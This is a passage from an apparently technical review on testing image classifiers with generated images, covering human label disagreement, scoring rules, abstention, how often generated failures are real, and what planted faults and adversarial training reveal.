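This rule makes a successful attack very hard to dispute, but it excludes many ordinary images, such as a bicycle half hidden by a parked car or a bird in the distance. A classifier could get all of these wrong and still win. This is acceptable for the contest because a single clear failure is enough to beat a classifier, and an attacker whose image is rejected can submit a similar one. A tester who wants to know how often a classifier fails can't discard difficult images so freely. The contest may never have used the rule, since the project page by Brown and colleagues lists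 only a warm-up with fixed attacks as under way and the contest itself as still to come.

### How often people disagree about photographs

Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, about 51 for each image, and released them as CIFAR-10H. They chose this dataset partly because its 32 × 32 pictures are hard to make out. People make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different classes that a small number of answers reveals little.

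In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) report that all the annotators agreed on 35.7% of these images, while eight trained classifiers all agreed on 83.5%. On half the images, the classifiers were unanimous and the people were not. Singh and Pakrashi take this to mean that classifiers often decide confidently where people see ambiguity.

The numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because one dissenting vote out of 51 breaks unanimity. Suppose every image were clear and each person hit the wrong button 2% of the time. All 51 people would agree on 0.98⁵¹, or 36%, of the images. Eight voters with the same error rate would agree on 0.98⁸, or 85%. The gap between people and classifiers could therefore come almost entirely from the number of voters.

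Careless mistakes can't explain all the disagreement, since dissenting votes tend to fall on related classes, such as deer and horse or cat and dog. Singh and Pakrashi also compared how uncertain the classifiers were about each image with how divided people were, a comparison that doesn't depend on unanimity. On CIFAR-10H and a set of facial expressions, the rank correlation was between 0.24 and 0.55, where 1 would mean that the classifiers' uncertainty and people's disagreement ranked the images in the same order.

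A different problem with ImageNet is that several labels can be right for the same image. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), its original annotators only had to confirm a single proposed label. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation images. They used several classifiers' predictions to list possible labels for each image, and kept the original label if all the classifiers agreed with it. Otherwise, five people judged each proposed label, answering "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure and "maybe" if not.

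The relabelling produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Beyer and colleagues discarded the other 3,163 images because they had no label. About 29% of the relabelled images showed several objects or belonged to a class that ImageNet lists under more than one name, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Under the new scoring, an answer is correct if it matches any label accepted for the image.

A single label can also reward a classifier for the wrong skill. Most ImageNet pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor and a keyboard. Choosing at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time, but two of the best classifiers matched it 71% of the time. They had evidently learned which correct label ImageNet's labeling procedure tends to produce.

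With generated tests, the tester has to check whether the classifier's answer is wrong, as well as whether the intended label is right. If the tester requests a monitor and the classifier returns "keyboard", judges may rightly agree that the image shows a monitor, but it may also show a keyboard. Mozumder and colleagues' insect tests included such a case, a moth on a daisy.

### Generated images near a class border

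Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous digits. Weiss and colleagues took MNIST's 10,000 test digits, looked through the 300 that a classifier was least certain about, and found only 18 that were possibly ambiguous. Searches that target the border between two classes produce many more ambiguous digits.

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, measured this for their latent search, SINVAD. Starting from 100 real digits and 100 real letters, they made three borderline versions of each, one with SINVAD and two with pixel perturbations. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled the original class and the rival class, from 1 to 5. The confusion score is

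5 − |rating for the rival − rating for the original|

An image rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" gets a confusion score of 1, and an image rated 3 for both gets a score of 5. Each group of four images included a real image and a SINVAD image. The SINVAD image was the most confusing in its group for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters, compared with 25% expected by chance. Static noise rated 1 for both classes would also score 5, so Kang and colleagues checked the sum of the two ratings. The sum averaged about 6 for both real and SINVAD digits, whereas it would be 2 for noise.

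Kang and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that their search stays among images that mean something to people. It is a drawback for a tester who wants clear mistakes. A few of the real images were also the most confusing in their group, and some of those were hard to identify.

An image on which classifiers disagree may still be clear to people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched BigGAN's input for images that two adversarially trained classifiers confidently assign to different classes. For each of the 1,008 images, ten people chose between those two classes. One person's choice matched another's 81.3% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used in the search, matched people's choices only 67.3% of the time.

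Reznik and colleagues also emphasise that the four classifiers used in the search agreed with people only 49% to 51% of the time. The average had to be 50%, however, because the two classifiers compared on each image always gave opposite answers, so each human choice matched exactly one of them. The result does show that none of the four did better than its rivals, even on images where all ten people agreed. People also had to choose between two classes and could not answer "neither", so some of the agreement may be about which class a strange object resembles more.

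People and classifiers can also draw the border between two classes in different places. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) blended the prompts "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions and generated 300 images with Stable Diffusion. People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" close to an even blend, while the classifiers generally switched at a smaller share of rabbit. An even blend isn't the correct border, because what it looks like depends on how a text encoder represents the two words. But if people's answers determine the label, the classifiers that switched earlier are wrong about the images between the two switching points.

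Weiss and colleagues make the more general point that a good classifier's border should run through the images that people find ambiguous. Where it runs outside them, the classifier mislabels the clear images between its border and the ambiguous ones. An image on the classifier's border can therefore reveal a fault if people find the image clear.

### Scoring a vote of three to two

The digit from the beginning has an intended label of "4", and it received three votes for "4" and two for "9". The classifier labels it "9", with a confidence of 0.70 for "9", 0.25 for "4" and 0.05 for the other digits combined. Suppose it is one of ten apparent failures, all intended as 4s and classified as 9s. The judges all choose "4" for six of them and split three to two on the other four.

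| Rule | Right answer for the split digit | Score for "9" | True failures among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 | Wrong | 10 of 10 |
| Unanimity | None established | Not counted as wrong | 6 of 10 |
| Discard split images | None | Left out | 6 of 6 |
| Soft label | 60% 4, 40% 9 | 0.6 of an error | 8.4 of 10 |
| Accept any label with two or more votes | 4 or 9 | Right | 6 of 10 |

The share of true failures ranges from 60% to 100% depending on the rule, with the same images, votes and classifier. Discarding split images also loses information that the last rule keeps. If the classifier had called the split digit a 2, every judge would have disagreed with it, so that would be a clear failure even though nobody knows whether the digit is a 4 or a 9.

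The soft label can also score the classifier's confidences. Peterson and colleagues use cross-entropy:

−Σ h(c) · log f(c)

Here h(c) is the share of people who chose class c, f(c) is the classifier's confidence in c, and a lower score is better. For the split digit, the score is −0.6 · log 0.25 − 0.4 · log 0.70 = 0.97, using natural logarithms. The best possible score is 0.67, for a classifier with confidences of 0.60 in "4" and 0.40 in "9". A second classifier that gives 0.98 to "4" and 0.01 to "9" scores 1.85. It returns the majority's answer but scores worse than the first classifier, which returned "9", because it gives almost no confidence to a class that two of the five people chose.

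Whether that ranking is fair depends on what the classifier is for. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that soft metrics measure how well the outputs match the spread of human answers, not how good the resulting decisions are. A mail-sorting machine must choose one destination for each letter, and if it sends a letter to the wrong town, it doesn't help that its 60% confidence matched the share of people who read the address the same way.

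Five votes are also too few for a reliable soft label. If three of five judges say "4", a 95% interval for the share of all readers who would say "4" runs from 15% to 95%. With 51 judges, as in CIFAR-10H, the margin of error around 60% is about 13 points. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, partly adjusts for small panels by adding one imaginary vote to each side. The share for "4" then falls from 60% to 4/7, or 57%, and a unanimous vote of five becomes 86% instead of 100%. A tester who keeps every individual vote can recalculate the results under a different rule later.

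### Experts and crowds

Beyer and colleagues compared their crowd with five computer vision experts on 256 images. The experts accepted 90.8% of the labels that a simple majority of the crowd accepted, but the crowd majority accepted only 71.8% of the labels that the experts accepted. If the same held for generated images, it would be fairly safe to trust a crowd that accepted the intended label, but the crowd would often reject that label wrongly and so hide true failures.

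The crowd's labels were more accurate when a statistical model estimated and accounted for each person's error rate. This was not enough for animals, so Beyer and colleagues added ImageNet's original label as a sixth vote, because it drew indirectly on experts' websites. This isn't possible for a generated animal, whose only earlier label is the one requested.

On other tasks, crowd labels predict expert judgment well. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares crowd soft labels with the judgment of three experts on each dataset. On average, the experts gave the proposed class a probability of about 0.75 to 0.85 in cases the crowd found clear, and 0.4 to 0.5 in cases it found ambiguous. They may still have disagreed with the crowd about individual objects.

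Showing the disputed images to a few experts helps to tell whether the crowd lacked knowledge or the images are ambiguous. If ornithologists all name the same bird, the image has a right label that the crowd didn't know. If they stay divided, more expertise probably won't help. A shape between a 4 and a 9 should count as ambiguous without expert review, since any adult who reads is already an expert on digits.

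### When to decline to answer

A classifier should decline to answer when the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for declining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for passing the image to a person. If "4" has a probability of 60% and "9" has 40%, answering "4" has an expected penalty of 0.4, so the classifier should decline. If "4" has a probability of 90%, the expected penalty is only 0.1, so it should answer. A test that accepts only "4" or "9" would count declining in the first case as a failure, even though it was the better decision.

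Different kinds of doubt also call for different responses. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a program that checks ultrasound images for cancer. If the patient has an implant that was rare in the training images, the program should refer the image to an expert, who won't be confused by the implant. If the image doesn't contain enough information for anyone to decide, the program should give probabilities, so that the patient can decide about further tests. If the input isn't an ultrasound image, the program should give no answer.

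Weissl and colleagues let human judges answer "Unsure" and report the share of such answers as an ambiguity score, but they note that a high score may also mean that the images make no sense. An "Unsure" option works better if judges can also say whether two classes fit the image or none does.

A classifier can decline to label an image at the right time only if it detects ambiguity, and the weak correlations found by Singh and Pakrashi suggest that its confidence is a poor guide. Training on ambiguous images may help. Weiss and colleagues generated digits that lie between two classes and checked whether classifiers ranked those two classes highest. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits did so for 32% of the images, and those also trained on ambiguous digits did so for 95%. However, the same program generated and labelled the training and test images, so the classifiers may do less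 well on images that people find ambiguous.

The test also has to penalize classifiers that abstain, or one could pass by never answering. Brown and colleagues let a classifier abstain on any image an attacker submits, but it must first answer correctly on at least 80% of a separate set of clean images.

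## How often generated test cases prove valid and correctly labelled

When people check apparent failures, they first discard images that show none of the task's classes, then images that show a different class from the intended one. The rest are true failures. In the widest comparison so far, Maryam and colleagues had people judge 1,819 apparent failures from 15 test generators, each run at two step sizes. Their counts total 1,177 valid images (65%), of which 634 still showed the intended class, so about 35% of the apparent failures were true failures. That share was 4% in one run and 92% in another.

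Published percentages are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. "Label preservation" usually means the share of valid images that still show the intended class. If 50 of 100 apparent failures are valid images and 40 of those show the intended class, label preservation is 80%, but only 40% of the apparent failures are real.

### Early results, 2018 to 2021

Song and colleagues collected the largest samples. They made 1,000 misclassified images of each digit for each of two classifiers with proofs of resistance to small perturbations. A majority of workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. Only about half of the 1s passed, which lowered both averages. The other nine digits averaged 91% and 92%, and the 8s reached 97% and 96%.

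In a second experiment they tried to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer, using 100 images for each pair of intended class and wrong answer. People confirmed the intended class for 85% of the handwritten digits, 84% of the house numbers and 91% of the faces. Adding a little pixel noise raised the percentage for house numbers to 92%, perhaps because the search could then change the classifier's answer without reshaping the digit as much. The noise made no difference for handwritten digits. For faces the percentage fell to 87%, but that task has only two pairs of classes, so the fall could be due to chance.

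In 2019 Dunn and colleagues got 80% with a GAN fine-tuned against one of the same two classifiers, compared with Song and colleagues' 89%. The gap may have little to do with the generation methods, because Song and colleagues took the majority of five answers per image, whereas the 80% appears to be an average over individual answers. Suppose 89% of the images show the intended digit and each person misreads a clear digit 8% of the time. Single answers would then match the intended digit about 82% of the time, while a majority of five would correct nearly all the misreadings and give about 89%.

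Comparisons within the 2019 study are safer. When the team attacked an ordinary classifier instead of the provably robust one, the share of true failures rose from 80% to 90%. By Bayes' rule, a weaker classifier should produce a rise of this kind. When the team wanted one particular wrong answer, fine-tuning raised the average share of true failures from 58% to 80%.

A year later, Dunn and colleagues measured how many labels are wrong before any search begins. In a typical experiment, judges rejected about 53 of the roughly 192 unaltered BigGAN images that the classifier had assigned to the intended class. The figure depends on the judges as well as the generator. For one classifier, judges rejected 39 of 158 images in one experiment and 69 of 164 in another, although both experiments should have contained nearly the same unaltered images.

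About 80% of the accepted images still showed their class after the search altered them. Without the first check, only about 58% (0.72 × 0.80) of the apparent failures would have been real, assuming the search never repairs a bad seed.

The highest early figure comes from Poursaeed and colleagues in 2021. About 99% of their StyleGAN images for LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, had the right label. The classes were ten kinds of scene plus cars and cats, which made a high figure easier to reach because a small change does not turn a bedroom into a bridge. The search also usually stopped after 2 to 10 small steps, so it was unlikely to change the class.

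### Five tools on the same tasks

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators and had 220 people judge the images, two per image. Two of the generators, SINVAD and the activation perturbations by Dunn and colleagues, use generative models. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of real images, and the fifth generator is DeepJanus. Each tool made 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, all intended as 5s. Every tool except DeepJanus also made 20 ImageNet pictures, all intended as pizzas.

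On house numbers, 67 of SINVAD's images were valid, or 90% of those on which the two assessors agreed, but only six of the 67 were still 5s. Activation perturbation kept the label more often, with 28 of its 61 valid images still 5s. On handwritten digits, nearly every image that the assessors agreed on was valid, but only 56 of SINVAD's 96 valid images and 50 of the 93 from activation perturbation were still 5s.

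Some of the loss on house numbers probably isn't caused by the generators. DLFuzz adds only faint noise to real images, which should leave the digit unchanged. People read 98 of its 99 valid handwritten digits as 5s, but only 35 of its 70 valid house numbers. The house-number photographs are 32 pixels wide and often include part of a neighbouring digit. If one person reads a photograph as a 5 and another reads it as a 6, they still agree that it shows a house number, so it counts as valid but presumably not as label-preserving.

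The assessors did not label the unaltered photographs, so it is unknown how many 5s they would have missed in those. However, they recognised the 5 in 41 of DeepXplore's 52 valid house numbers and in only six of SINVAD's 67, even though DeepXplore makes more visible changes. Blurry photographs therefore can't explain SINVAD's much lower rate.

On ImageNet, both generative tools used BigGAN and the same pool of assessors judged their images, so this comparison is unusually well controlled. All 20 images from activation perturbation were valid and showed pizza. The assessors agreed on only ten of SINVAD's 20 images. They accepted six of those as valid, and five showed pizza. The samples are small, but the gap between 20 and 5 is too wide to be chance.

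The percentage also depends heavily on the denominator. The five pizzas are 83% of the valid images, 50% of the images on which the assessors agreed, and 25% of the images the tool produced.

### Three families of generator

Maryam and colleagues used the same genetic search with three kinds of generator. They recruited 364 people for 182 surveys of about ten images each, so that two people saw each image. The table gives their counts for the larger initial step. Each cell lists apparent failures, then valid images, then valid images that kept the intended class.

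| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

The diffusion search on house numbers produced 95 apparent classifier failures, of which people confirmed four. On CIFAR-10, 37 of 87 apparent failures from the same kind of generator were true, about ten times the rate for house numbers. This kind of generator did best on pizzas at the smaller step, where 70 of 71 apparent failures were valid and 65 were true.

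Diffusion was therefore the best generator for photographs of objects and the worst for digits, at least at this step size. Maryam and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion had trouble adapting to greyscale digits when generating the seeds because it was trained on colour pictures. But house numbers are in colour, so this can't be the whole explanation. The low guidance scale during the search may also have contributed, because it weakened the prompt's influence on the image.

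Judged on validity alone, the teddy bear results would have looked much better. People accepted 82 of the 87 diffusion images as valid, but 36 of those 82 no longer counted as teddy bears.

The VAE has the highest share of true failures for teddy bears, at 64%, but the classifier could still recognise only 14 of its 100 starting pictures, so it produced just nine usable tests, compared with 46 from the diffusion model. The VAE's labels may have stayed correct more often because it started from real test images with known labels, rather than newly generated ones.

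These totals include disputed images. Of the 95 apparent failures among the house numbers generated by diffusion, 22 (23%) were valid. The published counts don't show how many of the other 73 were disputed and how many were invalid.

If people disagreed about these house numbers as often as they did about those in Riccio and Tonella's study, 23 to 30 of the 95 would be excluded. The valid share would then rise from 23% to about a third, still far below SINVAD's 90%, so the different denominators explain only a small part of the gap.

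Maryam and colleagues report that diffusion preserved 37 CIFAR-10 labels at the larger step and the GAN preserved 5. That is about seven times as many, but the paper's text says up to 32 times.

### Larger steps

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps invalidate more labels. The totals mostly support this finding. At the smaller step, 38% of apparent failures were real (271 of 715), compared with 33% at the larger step (363 of 1,104).

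Diffusion on house numbers is the clearest exception. With small steps, 15 of the 66 images the tester had to check were true failures, compared with 4 of 95 with large steps, a difference too big to attribute to chance.

More often the larger step is worth using. With the GAN on MNIST, it lowered the share of true failures from 5 of 8 to 42 of 96, but produced more than eight times as many from the same seeds. The two shares also describe different subsets of those seeds, because the small step found failures only for the few that were easiest to break. On ImageNet, where nearly every seed failed at both step sizes, the GAN's results barely changed. It produced 23 true failures from 85 teddy bears at each size.

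### What truncation adds

Merabishvili and colleagues made the most direct attempt to improve these rates. For each level of truncation, the StyleGAN setting that pulls images towards the average, they collected 25 images on which the classifier had changed its answer. Two people then judged whether each image was a valid example of the intended class and discussed any disagreements. Every image they accepted was therefore both valid and correctly labelled, and so a true failure of the classifier.

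On MNIST, mixing two classes without truncation gave 11 true failures out of 25 (44%), while truncating at ψ = 0.6 gave 20 out of 25 (80%). Because the samples are small, the 95% interval for the improvement is wide, from about 11 to 61 percentage points. The 0.6 setting was also the best of six fixed levels tested, and the results are noisy, so its score probably owes something to luck. At 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, people accepted 16, 14 and 17 images.

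People accepted 67 of 100 digit images across the four truncation settings from 0.5 to 0.8, compared with 23 of 50 across no truncation and 0.9. Moderate truncation probably helps on digits, but by closer to 20 percentage points than 36. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 13 accepted images to 17 at best. Clothing had little room to improve, because people accepted 23 of 25 images without truncation.

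The program can also choose the level of truncation separately for each seed. People accepted only 15 of 25 digits with this method, fewer than at ψ = 0.6, but the search used only 161 seeds. It found one true failure for every 11 seeds, compared with one for every 23 at ψ = 0.6 and one for every 46 without truncation. The better choice depends on whether the tester has less computing time or fewer people to check images.

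### Recent studies of diffusion images

*DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models and a diffusion model to alter existing images. Human assessors judged 300 of its altered ImageNet pictures and found that 299 (99.7%) had kept their label. The 300 were a random sample of everything the tool generated, not just the failures. Wrong labels are more common among failures, so this rate isn't comparable with the ones above.

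The result is still encouraging for tests of ImageNet classifiers. One wrong label in 300 is compatible with a true mislabelling rate of up to about 1.8%. At that rate, about 92% of a classifier's apparent failures would be real if it gets 20% of the correctly labelled images wrong, but only about a third would be real if it gets 1% wrong.

The results for driving scenes come from much less data. On the questions where the assessors reached a consensus, they found that the road was preserved in 92 of 93 cases, vehicles in all 24 and pedestrians in 11 of 13. With only 13 cases, the true share for pedestrians could be between about 55% and 98%. This figure most needs a larger sample, because pedestrians take up few pixels in a street scene and are easy to lose when a model redraws it.

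In their 2026 study of HyNeA, Weissl and colleagues had people judge realism separately from the label, but they still regard stylised or cartoon-like pictures as arguably invalid even when the object is recognisable. This is stricter than the definition Riccio and Tonella use, so the two definitions would give different shares of "valid" images.

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, published in November 2026, reports the newest human check. Seven people labelled 699 generated images between them, choosing whether each showed the intended object, the classifier's answer, both or neither. The "both" option helps identify images for which the classifier's answer is also right.

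People checked an automatic detector that filters out images without the intended object. They and the detector agreed on 521 images. The detector rejected 99 images in which people saw the object and passed 79 in which they didn't. It passed at most 600 images (521 + 79), so at least 13% of the images it passed lacked the intended object, according to the people. A few of these may be human errors, since only one person seems to have seen each image. Still, a benchmark that relies on this filter will count some correct answers as errors.

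### The main results together

The table gives the share of true failures among the apparent failures that people checked. Disputed images in the studies by Riccio and Tonella and by Maryam and colleagues count as unconfirmed, so the shares for those two studies are slightly too low.

| Study and test images | Checked | Valid | Intended class | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, MNIST, two classifiers | 10,000 each | – | – | 87%, 89% |
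| Song and colleagues, SVHN, no added noise | 100 per pair of classes | – | – | 84% |
| Dunn and colleagues, 2019, MNIST | 100 judges per digit | – | – | 80% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues, LSUN | 4,800 | – | – | about 99% |
| Riccio and Tonella, SINVAD, MNIST | 100 | 96 | 56 | 56% |
| Riccio and Tonella, SINVAD, SVHN | 100 | 67 | 6 | 6% |
| Riccio and Tonella, activation perturbation, SVHN | 100 | 61 | 28 | 28% |
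| Riccio and Tonella, activation perturbation, pizza | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Maryam and colleagues, GAN, MNIST, large steps | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| Maryam and colleagues, diffusion, SVHN, large steps | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| Maryam and colleagues, diffusion, CIFAR-10, large steps | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Maryam and colleagues, diffusion, pizza, small steps | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |
| Merabishvili and colleagues, MNIST, no truncation | 25 | – | 11 | 44% |
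| Merabishvili and colleagues, MNIST, ψ = 0.6 | 25 | – | 20 | 80% |

### Why the rates differ

The design of the search seems to matter most. Song and colleagues got 84% on house numbers, while the two later studies did very poorly on them, with the GAN in the study by Maryam and colleagues getting 18%. Both teams used a GAN that receives the requested label, and both classifiers were 95% to 96% accurate on ordinary house numbers. But Song and colleagues penalised the search for moving far from its starting point and for making a second classifier less confident in the requested label. The genetic search has no such penalties, and it doubles its step whenever it gets stuck.

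Part of that gap comes from the rules for combining answers. Suppose each person reads a blurry house number correctly 85% of the time. A majority of five would be right 97% of the time, but two people would both be right only 72% of the time. If an image counts as label-preserving only when both assessors name the intended digit, the stricter rule could account for about 25 points of the 66-point gap.

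Results on handwritten digits suggest the same pattern. In Byun and colleagues' study, random sampling produced about twice the share of true failures as a search for images the classifier was uncertain about. Searches that stop just past the classifier's decision boundary, such as those by Maryam and colleagues and Merabishvili and colleagues, also do worse on digits than Song and colleagues' search, which continues for a fixed number of steps. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to prove the pattern.

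The share also depends on the class, even within one dataset. In Song and colleagues' first experiment, it ranged from 48% to 97% depending on the digit, with the same generator, search and classifier. Riccio and Tonella tested only 5s and pizzas, so their figures could have been quite different if they had picked a 1 or a less distinctive food.

The effect of classifier strength is harder to isolate. The best evidence that weaker classifiers yield a larger share of true failures is the rise from 80% to 90% in the 2019 study by Dunn and colleagues. In the study by Maryam and colleagues, classifier accuracy falls from 99% on MNIST to 95% on SVHN, 86% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on ImageNet. Diffusion's share of true failures is much higher on the two harder tasks, as expected, but the GAN's share is lowest on CIFAR-10 and about the same for pizzas as for handwritten digits. The images change along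 with the classifiers, so these results can't separate their effects.

The way assessors are questioned probably affects the rates as well. Merabishvili and colleagues told their assessors the intended class and asked for a yes or no, which tends to produce more agreement than asking them to choose from a list of ten digits. If so, the 44% without truncation is higher than it would have been with the list.

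### Which comparisons are fair

Comparisons within a study are the most reliable when only one thing changes. Merabishvili and colleagues reused the same seeds at every truncation level. Maryam and colleagues used the same search, classifier and questions for each task, so their GAN and diffusion results can be compared directly. The comparison with their VAE is less fair because the VAE started from real images.

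The two most comparable studies are those of Song and colleagues and the fine-tuned GAN from 2019, which attacked the same digit classifier, but even there the voting rules could explain most of the difference in results. SINVAD's 90% validity and the diffusion model's 23% have different denominators, and SINVAD's true failures were nearly as rare as the diffusion model's, so these percentages don't show that SINVAD makes better images of house numbers.

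None of these rates applies to a new combination of generator, search and classifier. If a tester had 1,000 unchecked failures from the genetic search by Maryam and colleagues and knew nothing else about them, anywhere from about 40 to 920 could be true failures, based on the measured rates. Having people label a random sample of 100 would give the share of true failures to within about ten percentage points.

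## What the failing images show about the classifier

A true failure shows that the classifier got one image wrong. A developer usually wants a more general statement, such as "this classifier calls palaces castles when the sky is cloudy", because it helps them predict other errors and suggests how to fix the classifier.

### From failures to a fault

The tester first compares each true failure with its seed, which the classifier got right, and notes what changed. If clouds appeared in 40 of the 50 palaces that the classifier labelled "castle", clouds are a plausible cause. But the search probably altered the stonework and the light in the same images. Castles may also appear under cloudy skies more often than palaces do in the generator's training photographs, in which case any change towards "castle" could add clouds.

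A further experiment can separate these explanations. The tester takes 100 new palace images that the classifier labels correctly and adds clouds, changing as little else as possible. For comparison, the tester makes an equally large change to another part of the original images, such as the lawn. If the classifier returns "castle" for 45 of the images with added clouds but only 4 of those with a changed lawn, the clouds very likely cause the errors.

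DETECT, the tool by Chen and colleagues that changes one StyleGAN channel at a time, automates much of this. It found that two classifiers that detect glasses responded to different irrelevant features. The ResNet50 responded to eyebrow height and clothing, among others, and the vision transformer to face width, lighting and exposure. But the channels don't separate features perfectly, so one that adds glasses may also reshape the eyebrows slightly.

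This approach is less useful for a weak classifier. On dog breeds, where the classifier was 87.9% accurate, Chen and colleagues attribute many errors to underfitting or confusion between classes, so there may be no single misleading feature to find.

### Eight planted faults

In their 2021 study, Dunn and colleagues planted faults in eight networks to check whether failing images would reveal them. For each network, they chose two ImageNet classes and an irrelevant feature. They then trained the network on several hundred images in which that feature predicted the label, mislabelling some images where necessary. To confirm that each network had learned the bias, they tested it on two small sets of other images. It did well on the set with the same bias and badly on the set with the opposite bias.

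They then used activation perturbation to make 200 tests for each network, 100 starting from each class. They compared each test with its seed and counted those in which the planted feature had visibly changed in the expected direction, such as a sky clouding over as "palace" became "castle".

| Planted rule | Tests from the first class that show the fault | Tests from the second class that show the fault |
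|---|---|---|
| Wolf if in snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp if the colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd if the tongue is in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% |
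| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |

The average is 44%. Dunn and colleagues judged the images themselves, knowing which feature to look for. They acknowledge that their judgments were partly subjective, and they published many of the images so readers could check.

In practice, a tester doesn't know the fault in advance. If the tester looks at ten pairs and each has a 67% chance of showing the fault, the chance of seeing it at least three times is more than 99%. If each pair has only a 9% chance, as for pens that became "screwdrivers", the chance of seeing it at least three times is about 5%, so the tester would probably miss the pattern.

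The percentages would also be easier to interpret with a baseline. If the search visibly changed colour saturation in every image for unrelated reasons, about half the changes would go in the expected direction by chance. The 94% and 88% are far above that. The 9% for slope is convincing only if pens rarely tilted the other way, and the published percentages don't include changes in the opposite direction. Running the same search on a network without the planted fault would give another baseline.

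Dunn and colleagues put the rate for existing methods at 0%, since faint noise can't add clouds, and compare their own results with that figure. The comparison supports their claim that the generated tests can reach faults that pixel perturbations can't. It is weaker evidence that a tester could identify an unknown fault from the images.

The percentages may be low because a network learned some other feature that happened to accompany the planted one in its few hundred training images, or because the generator can't make the change. BigGAN seldom produces lemons surrounded by leaves, so the search could remove the leaves from an orange much more easily than add them to a lemon. A feature that never appears in the failures may therefore still mislead the classifier.

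Faults that nobody planted are harder to describe. Dunn and colleagues found at least 200 apparent failures for each pair of classes they tried on EfficientNet-B4, but no simple feature explained them. They argue that if the texture of fur is enough to tell lions from sunflowers, a network doesn't need to learn what a leg is. People may have no word for some of the features it uses.

### What the transfer experiment proves

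In Dunn and colleagues' transfer experiment, two adversarially trained ResNet50s correctly classified 56% and 53% of the pixel-perturbation tests for EfficientNet-B4, but only 27% and 24% of the generated tests.

The networks are only 58% and 55% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the pixel-perturbation tests were barely harder for them than those photographs.

Wrong labels could explain much of the gap between the two kinds of test. In the 2020 study by Dunn and colleagues, about 58% of the finished images would have shown the intended class if nobody had checked the seeds. If the share was the same in 2021, and the two networks did as well on the correctly labelled generated tests as on the pixel-perturbation tests, they would have scored about 32% and 31% (0.58 × 56% and 0.58 × 53%), not far above their actual scores.

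On tests made to fool an ordinary ResNet50, the same calculation predicts 21% and 19%, and the networks scored 25% and 22%. Wrong labels could account for that whole gap. The 58% comes from a different experiment, which used random target classes instead of similar ones, so it may not apply exactly. People would have to label the 2021 images to settle the question. Testing the two networks on the unaltered seeds would also show how many of the images they got wrong before the search altered them.

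The experiment shows that resisting pixel perturbations doesn't guarantee a high score on generated tests, but it doesn't prove that the generated tests expose a separate fault. Better evidence for that comes from the planted faults and from experiments that change an object's background or position in a real photograph.

### Better against noise, worse against coarse changes

The 2020 study also suggested that adversarial training can make a classifier weaker against coarse changes. The adversarially trained ResNet50s gave a chosen wrong answer after changes only about a third as large as those needed for the ordinary ResNet50. People had checked the labels of these images.

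Later experiments with backgrounds mostly agree. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against L2 perturbations and ten against L∞. They measured how much accuracy fell when an object's background came from a random class instead of its own. Accuracy fell more than it did for an ordinary network in nine of the ten L2-trained networks and five of the ten L∞-trained ones. In the worst L2 case they highlight, a ResNet50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary one.

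A second test used land birds and water birds. In 95% of the training images, land birds appeared on land and water birds on water. Swapping the backgrounds hurt all ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained networks more than it hurt the ordinary ones.

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ImageNet, so Moayeri and colleagues also divided each network's accuracy on difficult images by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was about the same for every network on noisy and blurred images, but it was lower for the adversarially trained ones on photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Their weakness therefore seems to involve setting and viewpoint more than image quality.

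A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why the type of training matters. Suppose a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who can change the features by a total of ε in L2 distance can move the sum by at most

ε√(w₁² + w₂²)

where w₁ is the weight on the bird's shape and w₂ the weight on the background. With an L∞ limit of ε, the most the attacker can move it is

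ε(|w₁| + |w₂|)

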